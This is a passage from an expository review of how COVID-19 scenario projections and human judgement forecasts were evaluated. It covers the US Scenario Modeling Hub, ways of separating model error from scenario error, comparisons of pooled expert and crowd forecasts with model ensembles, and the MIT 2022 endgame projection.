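About half the models on the Forecast Hub made predictions only up to four weeks ahead, but officials have to decide months ahead whom to vaccinate in the autumn. For these decisions they used scenario projections, which are harder to score than forecasts because hardly any scenario comes true exactly.

### Two ways to miss

Suppose a model projects COVID-19 hospital admissions over six months under two scenarios, one in which 30% of people take a new vaccine and one in which 50% do. In the end 40% take it, and hospitals admit 10,000 people.

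| | 30% scenario | 50% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Projected admissions | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Admissions if the scenario had come true | 13,000 | 7,000 |
| Actual admissions, at 40% coverage | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model error | +3,000 | +3,000 |
| Scenario error | +3,000 | −3,000 |
| Visible difference | +6,000 | 0 |

Let $P(x)$ be the projection for scenario $x$, $y(x)$ the outcome if that scenario had come true, and $y^*$ the actual outcome. Then

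$$\underbrace{P(x)-y^*}_{\text{visible difference}}=\underbrace{P(x)-y(x)}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{y(x)-y^*}_{\text{scenario error}}.$$

The model's projections are 3,000 too high in both scenarios, but in the 50% scenario the two errors cancel and the projection looks perfect. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, argue that evaluators should try to isolate the model error, because officials base decisions on what the model projects for each scenario. This is difficult because nobody can observe $y(x)$.

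How much a model error matters depends on the decision. This model's projection of 6,000 fewer admissions at 50% coverage than at 30% is exactly right, so an official could use it to judge what the extra vaccination achieves. But the model would mislead a hospital manager who needs the total number of admissions to plan beds.

### How the Scenario Modeling Hub worked

Most of the evidence on scenario projections comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began in December 2020, as vaccination was starting. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it completed 16 rounds of projections, each covering the next 12 to 52 weeks, and published 14 of them. It did not publish Round 8, which was for practice, or Round 10, which Omicron made obsolete before it could be released. Four to nine teams took part in each round, mostly with SEIR-type models.

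*The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* (Loo, Howerton and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps of a round. A coordinating group asked health officials, mainly at the CDC, which questions mattered, and spent one to three weeks agreeing on scenarios with the modeling teams. Each team then ran its model and submitted weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, with prediction intervals, for the states and the country. The teams discussed the results and could revise them before the coordinators combined them, much as in a Delphi study. The work took about five weeks on average.

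From Round 2 onwards, the four scenarios crossed two levels of one factor with two levels of another. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, distinguish factors that a decision-maker controls from uncertain factors that they don't. Crossing one of each can show whether the better policy stays better when the uncertain factor changes. A factor's role depends on who is deciding, so a vaccine recommendation is a decision for the CDC but an uncertainty for a hospital.

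The hub at first combined its models' projections by taking the median at each probability level, as the Forecast Hub did. It later switched to the linear opinion pool, which averages the probabilities the models assign to each outcome. Suppose one model projects 1,000 to 2,000 admissions in a week and another projects 5,000 to 6,000, with every number in each range equally likely. The median method gives a range of 3,000 to 4,000, to which both models assign zero probability. The linear opinion pool gives each original range a 50% chance, and its 90% interval runs from 1,100 to 5,900.

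The pool suits long projections because it treats the models as competing accounts of the future and preserves the differences between them. However, a single outlying model can make the intervals very wide, so the hub often used a trimmed version that drops the highest and lowest probabilities at each value. Pooling can also flatten a wave. If two models project equally high peaks in different weeks, the combined projection may peak lower than either, a problem the Scenario Modeling Hub (2022) acknowledged when it published Round 14.

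### Choosing which weeks to score

In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the scenarios had bracketed what happened. For example, scenarios that assume vaccination coverage of 70% and 80% bracket an actual coverage of 76%. The 14 published rounds had 28 axes, one for each factor that a round's scenarios varied. The evaluators could assess 19 of these axes, and the scenarios bracketed the true value on 14 of them.

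All five failures concerned vaccination. In Round 7, for example, coverage ended above both assumed levels, and in Round 16 it ended below both. The eight axes on waning immunity or the properties of variants all succeeded, although one study put Delta's transmissibility above the assumed range. Most of these scenarios described variants that the modellers already knew about, which made it easier to choose a suitable range. The count of 14 successes is also slightly generous. Round 3 qualified because coverage fell between the assumed levels in 14 of its 26 weeks, but in only four of the 16 weeks before Delta took over.

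The modellers could not bracket the properties of a variant they had not foreseen. When such a variant exceeded half of American infections, the evaluators treated the round's assumptions as invalid and dropped the round's remaining weeks. This happened in seven of the 14 rounds, at a mean of 22 weeks and a median of 16 weeks into the projection period, and removed 79 of the 400 projected weeks. The evaluators also excluded 29 weeks after early March 2023, when the main source of case and death counts closed, which left 292 weeks to score.

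For each remaining week, the evaluators kept the scenario whose assumptions best matched what happened. In 173 of the 292 weeks they could not choose between two scenarios, so they gave both equal weight.

Round 4, for example, produced the US projections for April to September 2021 that Borchering and colleagues published. Its scenarios combined two levels of vaccination with two levels of NPIs. Actual vaccination coverage fell between the assumed levels in only three of the 26 weeks, so the scenarios failed to bracket it. The evaluators excluded the last 13 weeks because Delta became dominant in late June. For the first 13, they chose the vaccination level closer to actual coverage but kept both NPI levels because they lacked adequate data on NPIs.

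In those first 13 weeks, the combined projection still showed a longer and larger wave than occurred. Dropping the Delta weeks removes the summer surge but does not explain this earlier error. The models may have been wrong, or Americans may have taken more precautions than either NPI scenario assumed.

### How well the selected projections did

The table gives the results for the selected weeks. The no-change model is the Forecast Hub's baseline, held at its starting level for the whole period. A relative weighted interval score below 1 means the hub's ensemble did better.

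| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% intervals | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% intervals | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to the no-change model | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

Combining the models corrected much of their overconfidence, but about a fifth of outcomes still fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals. The ensemble was also more dependable than any one model, scoring best in 19 of 42 combinations of round and outcome and among the top three in 39.

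Its performance relative to the no-change model varied greatly. For cases, the relative score ranged from 0.14 in the best round to 3.33 in the worst, so the no-change model scored much better in at least one round.

The projections did less well against four-week forecasts, which were usually better. This is unsurprising, because for a week five months into a round, the Forecast Hub's ensemble could use data up to four weeks before, while the scenario teams had only data from before the round began. The scenario ensemble did beat the forecasts for cases and hospital admissions in the two Omicron rounds and in Round 5, though the evaluators had dropped most of Round 5's weeks. An official who had to decide five months ahead could not have waited for the better forecast, but could have revised the plan when it arrived.

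Howerton and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble predicted the direction of change. They classed each week as rising, flat or falling according to the change over two weeks, with thresholds that put about a third of the observations in each class. The ensemble's median was right 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing and 34% for assuming that the current trend would continue. The four-week forecasts were also right 43% of the time.

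Rises were the hardest to predict and the most important for hospitals. When cases, admissions or deaths rose, the ensemble had projected a rise only 24% of the time and a fall 23% of the time. The evaluators call such reversals relatively rare, but during rises they were almost as common as correct projections. A cautious planner could have used the 95th percentile instead of the median. It caught 46% of the rises but gave more false alarms.

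### Why good assumptions were not enough

The Round 6 scenarios varied vaccination and the transmissibility of Delta, which the modellers knew was spreading, and the assumed range for each included what actually happened. Yet the ensemble missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, and its scores for Rounds 6 and 7 were the worst of the whole period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including unexpectedly fast waning of vaccine protection and changes in behaviour during the early-summer lull in cases. SEIRb was designed to represent this behavioural feedback.

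Although the projections scored poorly for those weeks, they still served as a warning that Delta would cause a resurgence, and officials would have been right to prepare for one.

The Omicron rounds were much more accurate. The hub published Round 11 on 31 December 2021 and revised scenarios 11 days later, using early data from South Africa. The assumptions about the variant's transmissibility and severity bracketed later estimates, and the ensemble followed the wave closely for three months. The evaluators are not certain why, but they note that Omicron evaded immunity so well that differences in immunity, a usual source of error, mattered less, and that behaviour, another usual source, was fairly stable.

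Round 13, which covered a year, is more relevant to how the pandemic would end. Its assumptions about waning immunity agreed with later studies, but its projections were poor and quickly got worse. All the teams used the same average duration of immunity and the same minimum level of protection, but the scenarios did not specify exactly how protection would decline to that minimum, and some models gave very different results depending on this. In Rounds 14 to 16, the teams anticipated further waves and their approximate size, but predicted their timing less accurately.

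### What the selection hides

Excluding the weeks after an unforeseen variant emerged makes sense for judging the models, but it makes the projections look more reliable as a guide to the future than they were. Readers of Round 4 in spring 2021 could not have known that its second half would be left out of the scoring. The excluded weeks include much of the Delta wave and the start of the Omicron wave, which did more than almost anything else to determine how the pandemic would end.

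Excluding the truncated weeks helped the scores. In 64 of 84 comparisons, the ensemble scored at least as well without those weeks as with them. This may be partly because the excluded weeks were further into the future.

Projections gain another advantage when evaluators choose the closest scenario afterwards, because forecasters had only one attempt. Howerton and colleagues concede that this could "tip the scales". But the selected projections scored better than both the rejected scenarios and the full, untruncated set in only 24 of the 42 combinations of round and outcome. They should have scored better if the models were accurate and the evaluators had picked the right scenarios, so some of the other projections were probably right for the wrong reasons.

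The evaluators could not assess nine of the axes. Two were not meant to bracket anything. Four concerned immune escape in the rounds after the first Omicron wave, for which no suitable data existed. The other three concerned NPIs. Mobility data and records of official policy were available, but they did not match what the scenarios specified, such as the share of people who would still comply with measures by a given month. In these cases the evaluators treated both levels as realistic, so the later rounds kept all their weeks partly because nobody could show that their variant assumptions were wrong.

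The gap matters most for non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), because people's response to risk had a large effect in the models that included it. The modellers supplied behaviour as an input from outside the model and could not measure its actual value afterwards. A model that predicts behaviour itself does not need that input, but an evaluator would then count any mistake about behaviour as model error.

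### Better ways to separate the errors

Howerton and Lessler tested the closest-scenario method in a simulation, where they could calculate what would have happened in every scenario. They created 50 artificial places with vaccination coverage between 30% and 50%, and had ten imperfect models project the size of an epidemic at exactly 30% and 50% coverage. Scoring each place on its closer scenario gave biased estimates of the model error, even though that scenario was never more than ten percentage points away, because the remaining difference in coverage affected the number of infections.

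They compared this with two alternatives:

- **Rerun the models.** Modellers enter the coverage that each place actually had and measure the error there. A statistical model then uses the errors from all the places to estimate what they would have been at 30% and 50%.
- **Estimate the missing outcomes.** A statistical model uses the differences between places to estimate how many people would have caught the disease in each place at 30% and 50%. Evaluators then compare the projections with those estimates.

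Rerunning the models and estimating the outcomes were both more accurate than the closest-scenario method. Rerunning the models reproduced the true spread of errors in 14 of 20 tests, compared with ten for estimating the outcomes. Howerton and Lessler still usually prefer estimating the outcomes, because modellers who rerun a model may be tempted to use what they have learned since. They see few cases for using the closest-scenario method, which Howerton had helped apply to the hub two years earlier.

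The simulation was an easy test because it used perfect data and models whose structure was close to the truth. Both methods also need a measurable factor that differs between places. Adherence to NPIs can't be measured unless somebody collects the data, and the prevalence of a variant that takes over every state within a few weeks differs little between states. Howerton and Lessler therefore recommend that organisers define scenarios on measurable scales and write the evaluation plan before making projections.

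In *Ensemble2*, Bay, St-Onge and colleagues (2024) used all four scenarios instead of choosing one. For each week, they took the median of the four scenarios' combined projections at each probability level, which gave a single range. For Rounds 5 to 16, they found these ranges well calibrated overall, and better than the equivalent ranges from single models. This approach tests the scenarios and the models together, which is closer to what the public wants to know. It makes less sense when one axis of the scenarios is a policy choice, because half the scenarios may then describe a policy the government has already rejected.

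### Scenarios after the emergency

The hub continued after the emergency ended, with more scenarios and a stronger focus on vaccination. At a workshop described in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the epidemiologist Cécile Viboud called the June 2023 round the "mega round" because it had six scenarios and a two-year horizon.

Round 18, which covered April 2024 to April 2025, is the best later test. Nine teams modeled three possible vaccine recommendations (none, people at high risk, everyone), each at two rates of immune escape. A vaccine based on a strain from April 2024 would be 20% less effective against symptomatic infection by the strains of April 2025 at the lower rate, and 50% less effective at the higher rate. Under the scenario most like the previous year, the teams projected 814,000 hospital admissions and 54,000 deaths, with the main peak between mid-December and mid-January.

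*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger wave came in the summer, peaking in the second half of August, and a smaller one followed in January. The variant that spread in the summer, KP.3.1.1, had high immune escape, while the winter variant, XEC, had very little. The scenarios had assumed that the virus would escape immunity at a constant rate. Projecting with two such rates can bracket the total change over a year, but can't show when in the year it will happen.

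The 95% intervals for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of outcomes, which Loo and colleagues take as support for the projections. But the intervals were wide, so this support is weaker than it looks. The range for deaths over the whole year was 17,000 to 98,000. Hospital admissions were harder to check because fewer than three quarters of hospitals reported them between May and November 2024.

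Loo and colleagues stress that they made the projections to compare vaccine policies, not to forecast. In the projections with high immune escape, recommending the vaccine to everyone prevented 28,000 more hospital admissions than recommending it only to people at high risk. They acknowledge that the absolute benefit may be too high, because the summer wave left many people with fresh immunity before the vaccine arrived, but they expect the relative differences between policies to hold. That is plausible, since the error could cancel out when policies are compared, as the constant model error did in the vaccination example above, but nobody has tested it because only one of the policies took effect.

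An earlier comparison had a similar weakness. Round 9 projected that vaccinating children aged five to 11 would prevent 7% to 9% of cases, hospital admissions and deaths between November 2021 and mid-March 2022 if no new variant arrived. The CDC's vaccine advisers used this result in November when they recommended vaccinating that age group, but a new variant, Omicron, was dominant before the end of December.

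All the scenarios in Round 19, which covered April 2025 to April 2026, concerned vaccination. Nande, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination*, combined two eligibility rules with two starting dates, late June and mid-August, and added a scenario without vaccination. In the projections, vaccinating high-risk people starting in mid-August prevented 90,000 admissions, and extending eligibility to everyone prevented 26,000 more. Also moving the start to late June prevented another 15,000, but the interval, from −3,000 to 33,000, includes zero. This design is useful for choosing between policies, but the scenarios don't contrast assumptions about the virus, so evaluators can't check whether two such assumptions bracketed what happened.

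Other organisers kept the virus as the main uncertainty. CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) has two scenarios, one without a significant new immune-escape variant and one in which a variant with moderate immune escape may become dominant. According to ECDC's *RSV Round 1 (2025/26)*, European scenarios for the winter and spring of 2024–25 varied how quickly vaccine protection against COVID-19 wanes.

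Later rounds of the American hub also asked each team for 100 complete simulated epidemics, because separate intervals for each week do not show which high weeks belong to the same simulated wave. Sherratt (2024) found that such trajectories let a projection be updated repeatedly without teams rerunning their models. Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026) did this for American influenza projections in *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*. As new data arrived, their method favoured the trajectories that fitted the data and calculated how probable each scenario had become.

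Runge and colleagues had pointed out that scenarios can be combined into a forecast if they cover the main uncertainties and are given suitable probabilities. In retrospective tests on the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25, the adaptive method was more accurate than the original projections and identified the likeliest scenarios early in the season. But it can only select from epidemics that the teams have already simulated, so it would not have predicted the Omicron wave from projections that did not include such a variant.

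## Scoring the forecasts people made by judgement

A person who reads the news can immediately take a lockdown or a new variant into account, while a model can do so only if somebody has included it. People can also make forecasts about next winter before there is enough data to fit a model. From February 2020, several research groups asked people for numerical forecasts, which evaluators could later score, unlike most of the written scenarios and Delphi exercises. The forecasters could consult published models, so these studies don't compare models with unaided intuition.

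### What experts and the public expected in April 2020

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modellers, and the rest were mainly clinicians and epidemiologists. Each person gave a best estimate of four quantities at the end of the year, and a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

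| | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

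The experts were closer to the outcome than the public on every question, even when compared only with the quarter who scored best on a numeracy test. But the experts were badly overconfident, since about 75% of their ranges should have contained the outcome and far fewer did.

Only the first outcome is a direct count. The other three rely on an IFR that Imperial College London estimated in October 2020, so an error in that estimate would affect all three. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the last two questions because they had read early estimates of the IFR. The survey also asked for the best estimate before the range, which tends to keep people's ranges too close to their first number.

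Forecasts in other surveys from those weeks were also too low. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, health workers made better predictions than other people, but both groups underestimated the pandemic's size and duration. Recchia and colleagues cite a German survey from mid-March in which deaths passed the median forecast for the end of the year within 16 days.

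### Turning several ranges into one forecast

To score a group's joint forecast, researchers first turn each range into a probability distribution. Recchia and colleagues spread 75% of the probability evenly over the range. They spread the other 25% evenly over a margin on each side, half as wide as the range, and cut the margins off at impossible values such as negative deaths.

Suppose expert A expects 20,000 to 60,000 deaths and expert B expects 10,000 to 30,000. A's distribution then runs from 0 to 80,000 and B's from 0 to 40,000. Recchia and colleagues averaged the probabilities in a linear pool, as the Scenario Modeling Hub did. The Forecast Hub at first averaged the percentiles instead.

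| | Expert A | Expert B | Average of probabilities | Average of percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 75% | 20,000–60,000 | 10,000–30,000 | 11,400–53,300 | 15,000–45,000 |
| Highest possible value | 80,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Chance of more than 50,000 deaths | 31% | 0% | 16% | 8% |
| Chance of more than 70,000 deaths | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

Averaging the experts' percentiles produces a range whose width is the average of theirs, 30,000 in this case. Averaging their probabilities produces a wider range because it also reflects the disagreement between them. The extra width is usually an advantage when forecasters are overconfident. Here, the range from averaging percentiles would have excluded the actual toll of 75,346.

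### Weekly questions for American modellers

*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of people who model infectious diseases, conducted from 18 February to 11 May 2020. In all, 41 experts took part, with about 19 in an average week. They answered 73 questions, 48 of which later had a measurable answer.

In the early surveys, McAndrew and Reich asked for the smallest, most likely and largest possible values. They turned each answer into a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the other two. Someone who answered 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 deaths would give a 32% chance to more than 250,000 and no chance to more than 500,000. They later asked for percentiles instead, to make the request clearer. They then averaged the probabilities with equal weights.

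On 16 March, when the United States had fewer than 100 COVID-19 deaths, the pool gave a 66% chance to more than 100,000 by the end of the year and about 45% to more than 250,000. Over five surveys up to 4 May, its central estimate ranged from 150,000 to just over 250,000. The reported toll was 336,802, above every central estimate but inside every interval. IHME's late-March forecast had the epidemic almost over by the summer, so the modellers' judgement was the better warning. But the pool's intervals were too wide for detailed planning. The 16 March interval ran from 6,000 to more than half a million.

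The experts also forecast how many cases the country would have reported by the end of each week. Their pooled median was 51% too low on average in the first four surveys and 2.5% off in the other nine, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel in that average. All 13 of the 90% intervals contained the outcome. McAndrew and Reich suspect that the intervals were too wide, but the 13 successes are weak evidence of that, because 13 independent, well-calibrated intervals would all contain the outcome about a quarter of the time.

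The same panel seems to have done worse when forecasting two weeks ahead. In mid-March, the upper end of its 80% interval for reported cases by 29 March was 81,500, according to Recchia and colleagues, but the count reached 139,061. They took the interval from a news article. *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions an unresolved claim that the article had misdated the forecasts.

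The pooled forecast was more dependable than those of individual experts. It ranked in the top half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, though it was rarely the most accurate. Giving more weight to experts with better past scores did not significantly improve it, because the same experts did not keep doing well.

The panel also answered what-if questions. On 27 April it expected Georgia to have 1,044 cases a day in mid-May if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it did not. The actual number was closer to 487. McAndrew and Reich count this as a success because the state extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. But Georgia had begun to reopen businesses, so one could equally say that the experts made the same mistake as the model that predicted 23,000 deaths there, though a far smaller one. The panel did better on Texas, where it expected 1,358 cases a day if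 the state reopened further, which it did. That forecast was off by 23%.

The experts added little to the models when estimating quantities that nobody could observe. In early March, their estimates of total infections agreed with those of models from the same time, but most estimates made a year later were hundreds of times higher than both.

### People against ensembles of models

In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) asked people for weekly forecasts of cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead, from October 2020 to March 2021. Participants used a web page to set the median and width of a distribution, which started from the latest observed value. The researchers averaged the participants' percentiles and compared the result with an ensemble of the other models (about five on average) on the German and Polish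 Forecast Hub.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise from May to August 2021 in a follow-up, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, with the European hub's ensemble as the comparison. This time they took the median of the percentiles, and they scored the forecasts both on the ordinary scale and after taking logarithms. On the ordinary scale, a forecast of 200,000 cases when 100,000 occur is penalised ten times as much as a forecast of 20,000 when 10,000 occur. On the log scale the penalties are equal, because both forecasts are twice the outcome.

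The table shows the crowd's weighted interval score for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the ensemble's score. Values below 1 mean the crowd did better.

| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK, log scale | 0.96 | 0.99 |

One possible explanation for the German and Polish results is that deaths follow cases after a delay, which a model can calculate better than a person can guess. Future cases depend more on policy, behaviour and testing, and people may have information about these that the models lack.

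The British results don't fit this pattern. Vaccination, the Delta variant and a younger mix of patients were changing the ratio of deaths to cases that summer, and Bosse and colleagues suggest that some models may have adjusted more slowly than people. Deaths also rose quite steadily, which made them easier to extrapolate. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) scored six monthly rounds of forecasts for the United States from the first half of 2021. The crowd's median forecast was off by an average of 7% for deaths, compared with 10% for the Forecast Hub's ensemble. For cases, both were off by about 33%. The crowd did badly on the prevalence of new variants, with an average error of 57%. Together, the studies do not support a general rule that people are better at forecasting cases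 and models are better at forecasting deaths.

The crowd and the models were generally poor at anticipating turning points. Both expected German cases to keep rising past their November 2020 peak. The crowd adjusted fastest afterwards, possibly because its members knew about the partial lockdown and stricter testing rules announced that month. It also adjusted fastest in Poland, but the Hub's ensemble captured the December peak in Polish deaths well and the crowd did not. In Britain, both the crowd and the ensemble overshot the peak in cases on 17 July 2021 and kept predicting too many for three weeks. They then expected deaths to fall too, but deaths kept rising.

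The evidence on longer horizons is also mixed. The crowd's case forecasts scored better than the ensemble's at all four horizons in Germany and Poland, but in Britain the ensemble's scored better at four weeks on both scales.

### How overconfident people were

| Forecast | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| British experts individually, deaths by end of 2020 | 75% | 36% |
| British public individually, deaths by end of 2020 | 75% | 10% |
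| American modellers pooled, cases within a week | 90% | 100% |
| German and Polish crowd, cases two weeks ahead | 90% | 55% |
| German and Polish crowd, cases four weeks ahead | 90% | 38% |
| British crowd, cases two weeks ahead | 90% | 69% |
| British crowd, deaths two weeks ahead | 90% | 85% |

In the German and Polish study, people hardly widened their intervals for more distant weeks, so the share of outcomes that fell inside them dropped sharply, even though their central forecasts of cases remained better than the ensemble's. The models' intervals for cases were also too narrow. In Britain, the hub ensemble's intervals covered 69% of outcomes, the same share as the crowd's.

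Different pooling methods probably explain part of the contrast between the American modellers and the European crowds. McAndrew and Reich averaged probabilities, which widens the range when people disagree, while Bosse and colleagues combined percentiles, which does not.

### Who took part, and who stayed

Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media but drew the public from survey panels, with quotas for age and sex. Experts who volunteer for a forecasting survey may be more confident or more interested in the subject than other experts. The comparison is therefore better evidence about these volunteers than about scientists who advise governments.

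Dropping out was a bigger problem in the repeated studies. The German and Polish crowd had 32 members, but a typical forecast combined only six people's answers, and the only two people who took part every week were study authors. The British study offered prizes of up to £100 and attracted 90 participants, but most made only one submission, and four of its authors supplied 22% of the forecasts. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* (Davies and Ferris, 2022) describes two COVID-19 contests for public health specialists in training in England. Most participants beat the benchmark, but only nine of the original 17 came back for the second.

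The people who forecast a peak may not be the same people who forecast the quiet weeks before it, so a change in accuracy may only reflect a change in who took part. Individual averages are also misleading when some people answer only in easy weeks. Bosse and colleagues therefore compared experts with others in Britain by building a separate ensemble from each group. The experts did slightly better on cases. On deaths, which group did better depended on the scale used, and the two groups combined beat either one alone at two weeks. Participants decided for themselves whether they counted as experts, and each group had only about ten members in a typical week.

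### Combining people with models

*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) put the American forecasts scored by Codi and colleagues into an ensemble with forecasts from 46 computational models. The human forecasts came from Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, two public forecasting websites. Adding the human forecasts improved predictions of cases but did not clearly improve predictions of deaths.

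Combining the human and model forecasts was difficult because many were missing at the Hub's deadline, on average 71% of a person's possible forecasts and 34% of a model's. The researchers tried several ways of filling the gaps, and the apparent benefit of combining depended on which they used. With only 12 outcomes to predict, some methods could look good by luck. Cases and deaths were also mostly falling during those months, so the study provides little evidence about how a combined ensemble would handle a new wave.

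The German and Polish study tested the same idea by recalculating the Hub's ensemble. Adding the crowd's forecasts and a simple model that projected the latest reproduction number cut the error of two-week-ahead case forecasts by 10%, but slightly increased the error for deaths. Another of the researchers' models, which calculated deaths from earlier cases, performed worse than the ensemble but improved it when added. A forecast can help a combination if its errors differ from those of the other members, so evaluators shouldn't reject a crowd just because it ranks below the ensemble.

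In another kind of hybrid, used in the British study, participants forecast the effective reproduction number, $R$, and a model converted it into cases and deaths. Participants could preview the resulting case forecasts, which were about as accurate as direct ones. They could not preview the death forecasts, and the error for these was about twice the ensemble's. The model assumed that the recent ratio of deaths to cases would continue, and participants could not correct this assumption.

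Evidence from another disease suggests that people and models may make different mistakes. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 Ebola experts as an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo declined in late 2019 and early 2020. The experts' pooled forecasts were about as good as those of two models, but the experts together overestimated how many districts would have at least two cases in a month, and the models tended to be better at ranking districts by risk.

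### Forecasts more than a few months ahead

Most of these forecasts looked no more than four weeks ahead, which is too short to test judgement about how a pandemic will end. One of the few direct comparisons over a longer period uses forecasts from early May 2020 of American deaths by the end of that year. McAndrew and Reich's experts gave a median of 256,000 and an 80% interval of 118,000 to 1.2 million, while the Metaculus crowd gave a median of 197,000 and an 80% interval of 120,000 to 460,000. Both intervals contained the reported 336,802. The experts' median was closer, but Metaculus did better on a weighted interval score based on the median and that one interval (about 69,000 against 99,000, where lower is better), because its interval was much narrower. This comparison covers only one question, so it cannot establish which group was better.

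Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022) evaluates forecasts on nine questions by the company's "superforecasters", people it selects for their accuracy. It uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities and here runs from 0 to 2. A forecast of 80% for something that happens scores $0.2^2+0.2^2=0.08$. The company calls scores below 0.1 highly accurate, but it was evaluating its own product, and nine questions is a very small sample.

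Few public scored forecasts in general look more than about a year ahead, according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions on Metaculus with a forecast that was made five years before the answer and could be scored. No sound evaluation yet shows how well a forecasting platform predicts the long-term course of a pandemic.

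### Whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers

Organisers should probably recruit both subject experts and practised forecasters. The experts in April 2020 clearly outperformed the general public, but that result doesn't show whether they would outperform people who forecast regularly and see their scores. Prizes and reminders did not keep most volunteers, so it may be worth paying a core group to answer every round. Organisers should score their own forecasts separately.

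Human judgement is most useful for questions that models cannot yet answer, such as whether a government will close schools before a given date. Asking forecasters for percentiles is clearer than asking for the "largest possible" value, and asking for the range before the best estimate may reduce overconfidence. Munday and colleagues instead had experts place 20 chips, each representing a 5% probability, on ranges of possible case numbers.

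Officials deciding whether to adopt a policy need separate forecasts with and without it. If people predict few cases because they expect a lockdown, their forecast is not a reason to cancel the lockdown. Organisers must also define each condition precisely enough to tell afterwards whether it was met, as the Georgia question shows.

Equal weights are a sensible default until the same people have answered many questions. If the forecasters' intervals have been too narrow, the organiser can average probabilities instead of percentiles, or widen the pooled interval using past errors. For deaths in the next two weeks, a good model ensemble is the natural starting point, and the organiser should add the crowd's forecast only if past rounds show that doing so helps. The argument for including people from the start is stronger for cases, and for the first weeks of an outbreak, when few models exist.

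## The MIT endgame projection of 2022 and what happened afterwards

Hazhir Rahmandad and John Sterman, professors at MIT's Sloan School of Management, looked further ahead than most forecasters. In *Quantifying the COVID-19 endgame*, they asked whether countries could end all non-pharmaceutical interventions and still find the number of deaths tolerable. Their model covered 93 countries with a combined population of about five billion.

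### The question and the model

Rahmandad and Sterman inferred how many deaths each country would tolerate from how high deaths had risen before it sharply cut contacts. They compared this tolerance with the deaths they expected without any NPIs. They counted voluntary isolation and masking as NPIs, so without NPIs people would behave much as they did in 2019.

The group's earlier 92-country model covered only the first year of the pandemic. In the new one, immunity from infection and vaccination waned, new variants could emerge, and treatments kept improving. People and governments continued to respond to the risk of severe disease and death.

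In an earlier conference abstract, Rahmandad and Sterman estimated that vaccines, past infections, better treatment and the milder Omicron variant had already cut the IFR roughly tenfold since the first year. Applied to the group's estimate of 0.51% for 2020, that would give about 0.05%. But they expected repeated waves of reinfection because Omicron spread easily and immunity faded quickly.

MIT Sloan announced the results on 21 September 2022, when COVID-19 was killing 450 to 500 Americans a day. In the projection, daily deaths would stay at or above that summer's level and could exceed 1,000 in some winter months if the United States kept responding to deaths as it had before. The announcement did not specify which winters.

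Bangladesh, Colombia, Iran and South Africa had responded weakly in the past and might already be entering a new normal in which they tolerated the deaths from uncontrolled transmission. Responding even less would have changed little. If countries dropped their NPIs, Rahmandad expected cases and deaths to increase most in those that had controlled the virus well, such as China, New Zealand, South Korea, Australia and Japan. China was probably not one of the 93 countries, since the earlier 92 had almost five billion people without it, so his remark about China seems to go beyond the model's results.

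### A worked test of tolerance

The earlier SEIRS example, with an $R_0$ of 5, one year of immunity and an IFR of 0.05%, gives about 128,000 American deaths a year, or 1.07 per million people per day, if nobody takes precautions. The SEIRb response equation with $\gamma = 1$ gives the amount by which a country would reduce transmission in response to that many deaths if it behaved as it had in the past. Transmission falls by 10% if responsiveness $\alpha$ is 0.1, because $1/(1+0.1\times1.07)$ is about 0.90, and by 91% if $\alpha$ is 10. A country with an $\alpha$ of 0.1 could therefore drop its NPIs with little change in behaviour, while one with an $\alpha$ of 10 would be accepting a death rate that had previously made it cut almost all transmission.

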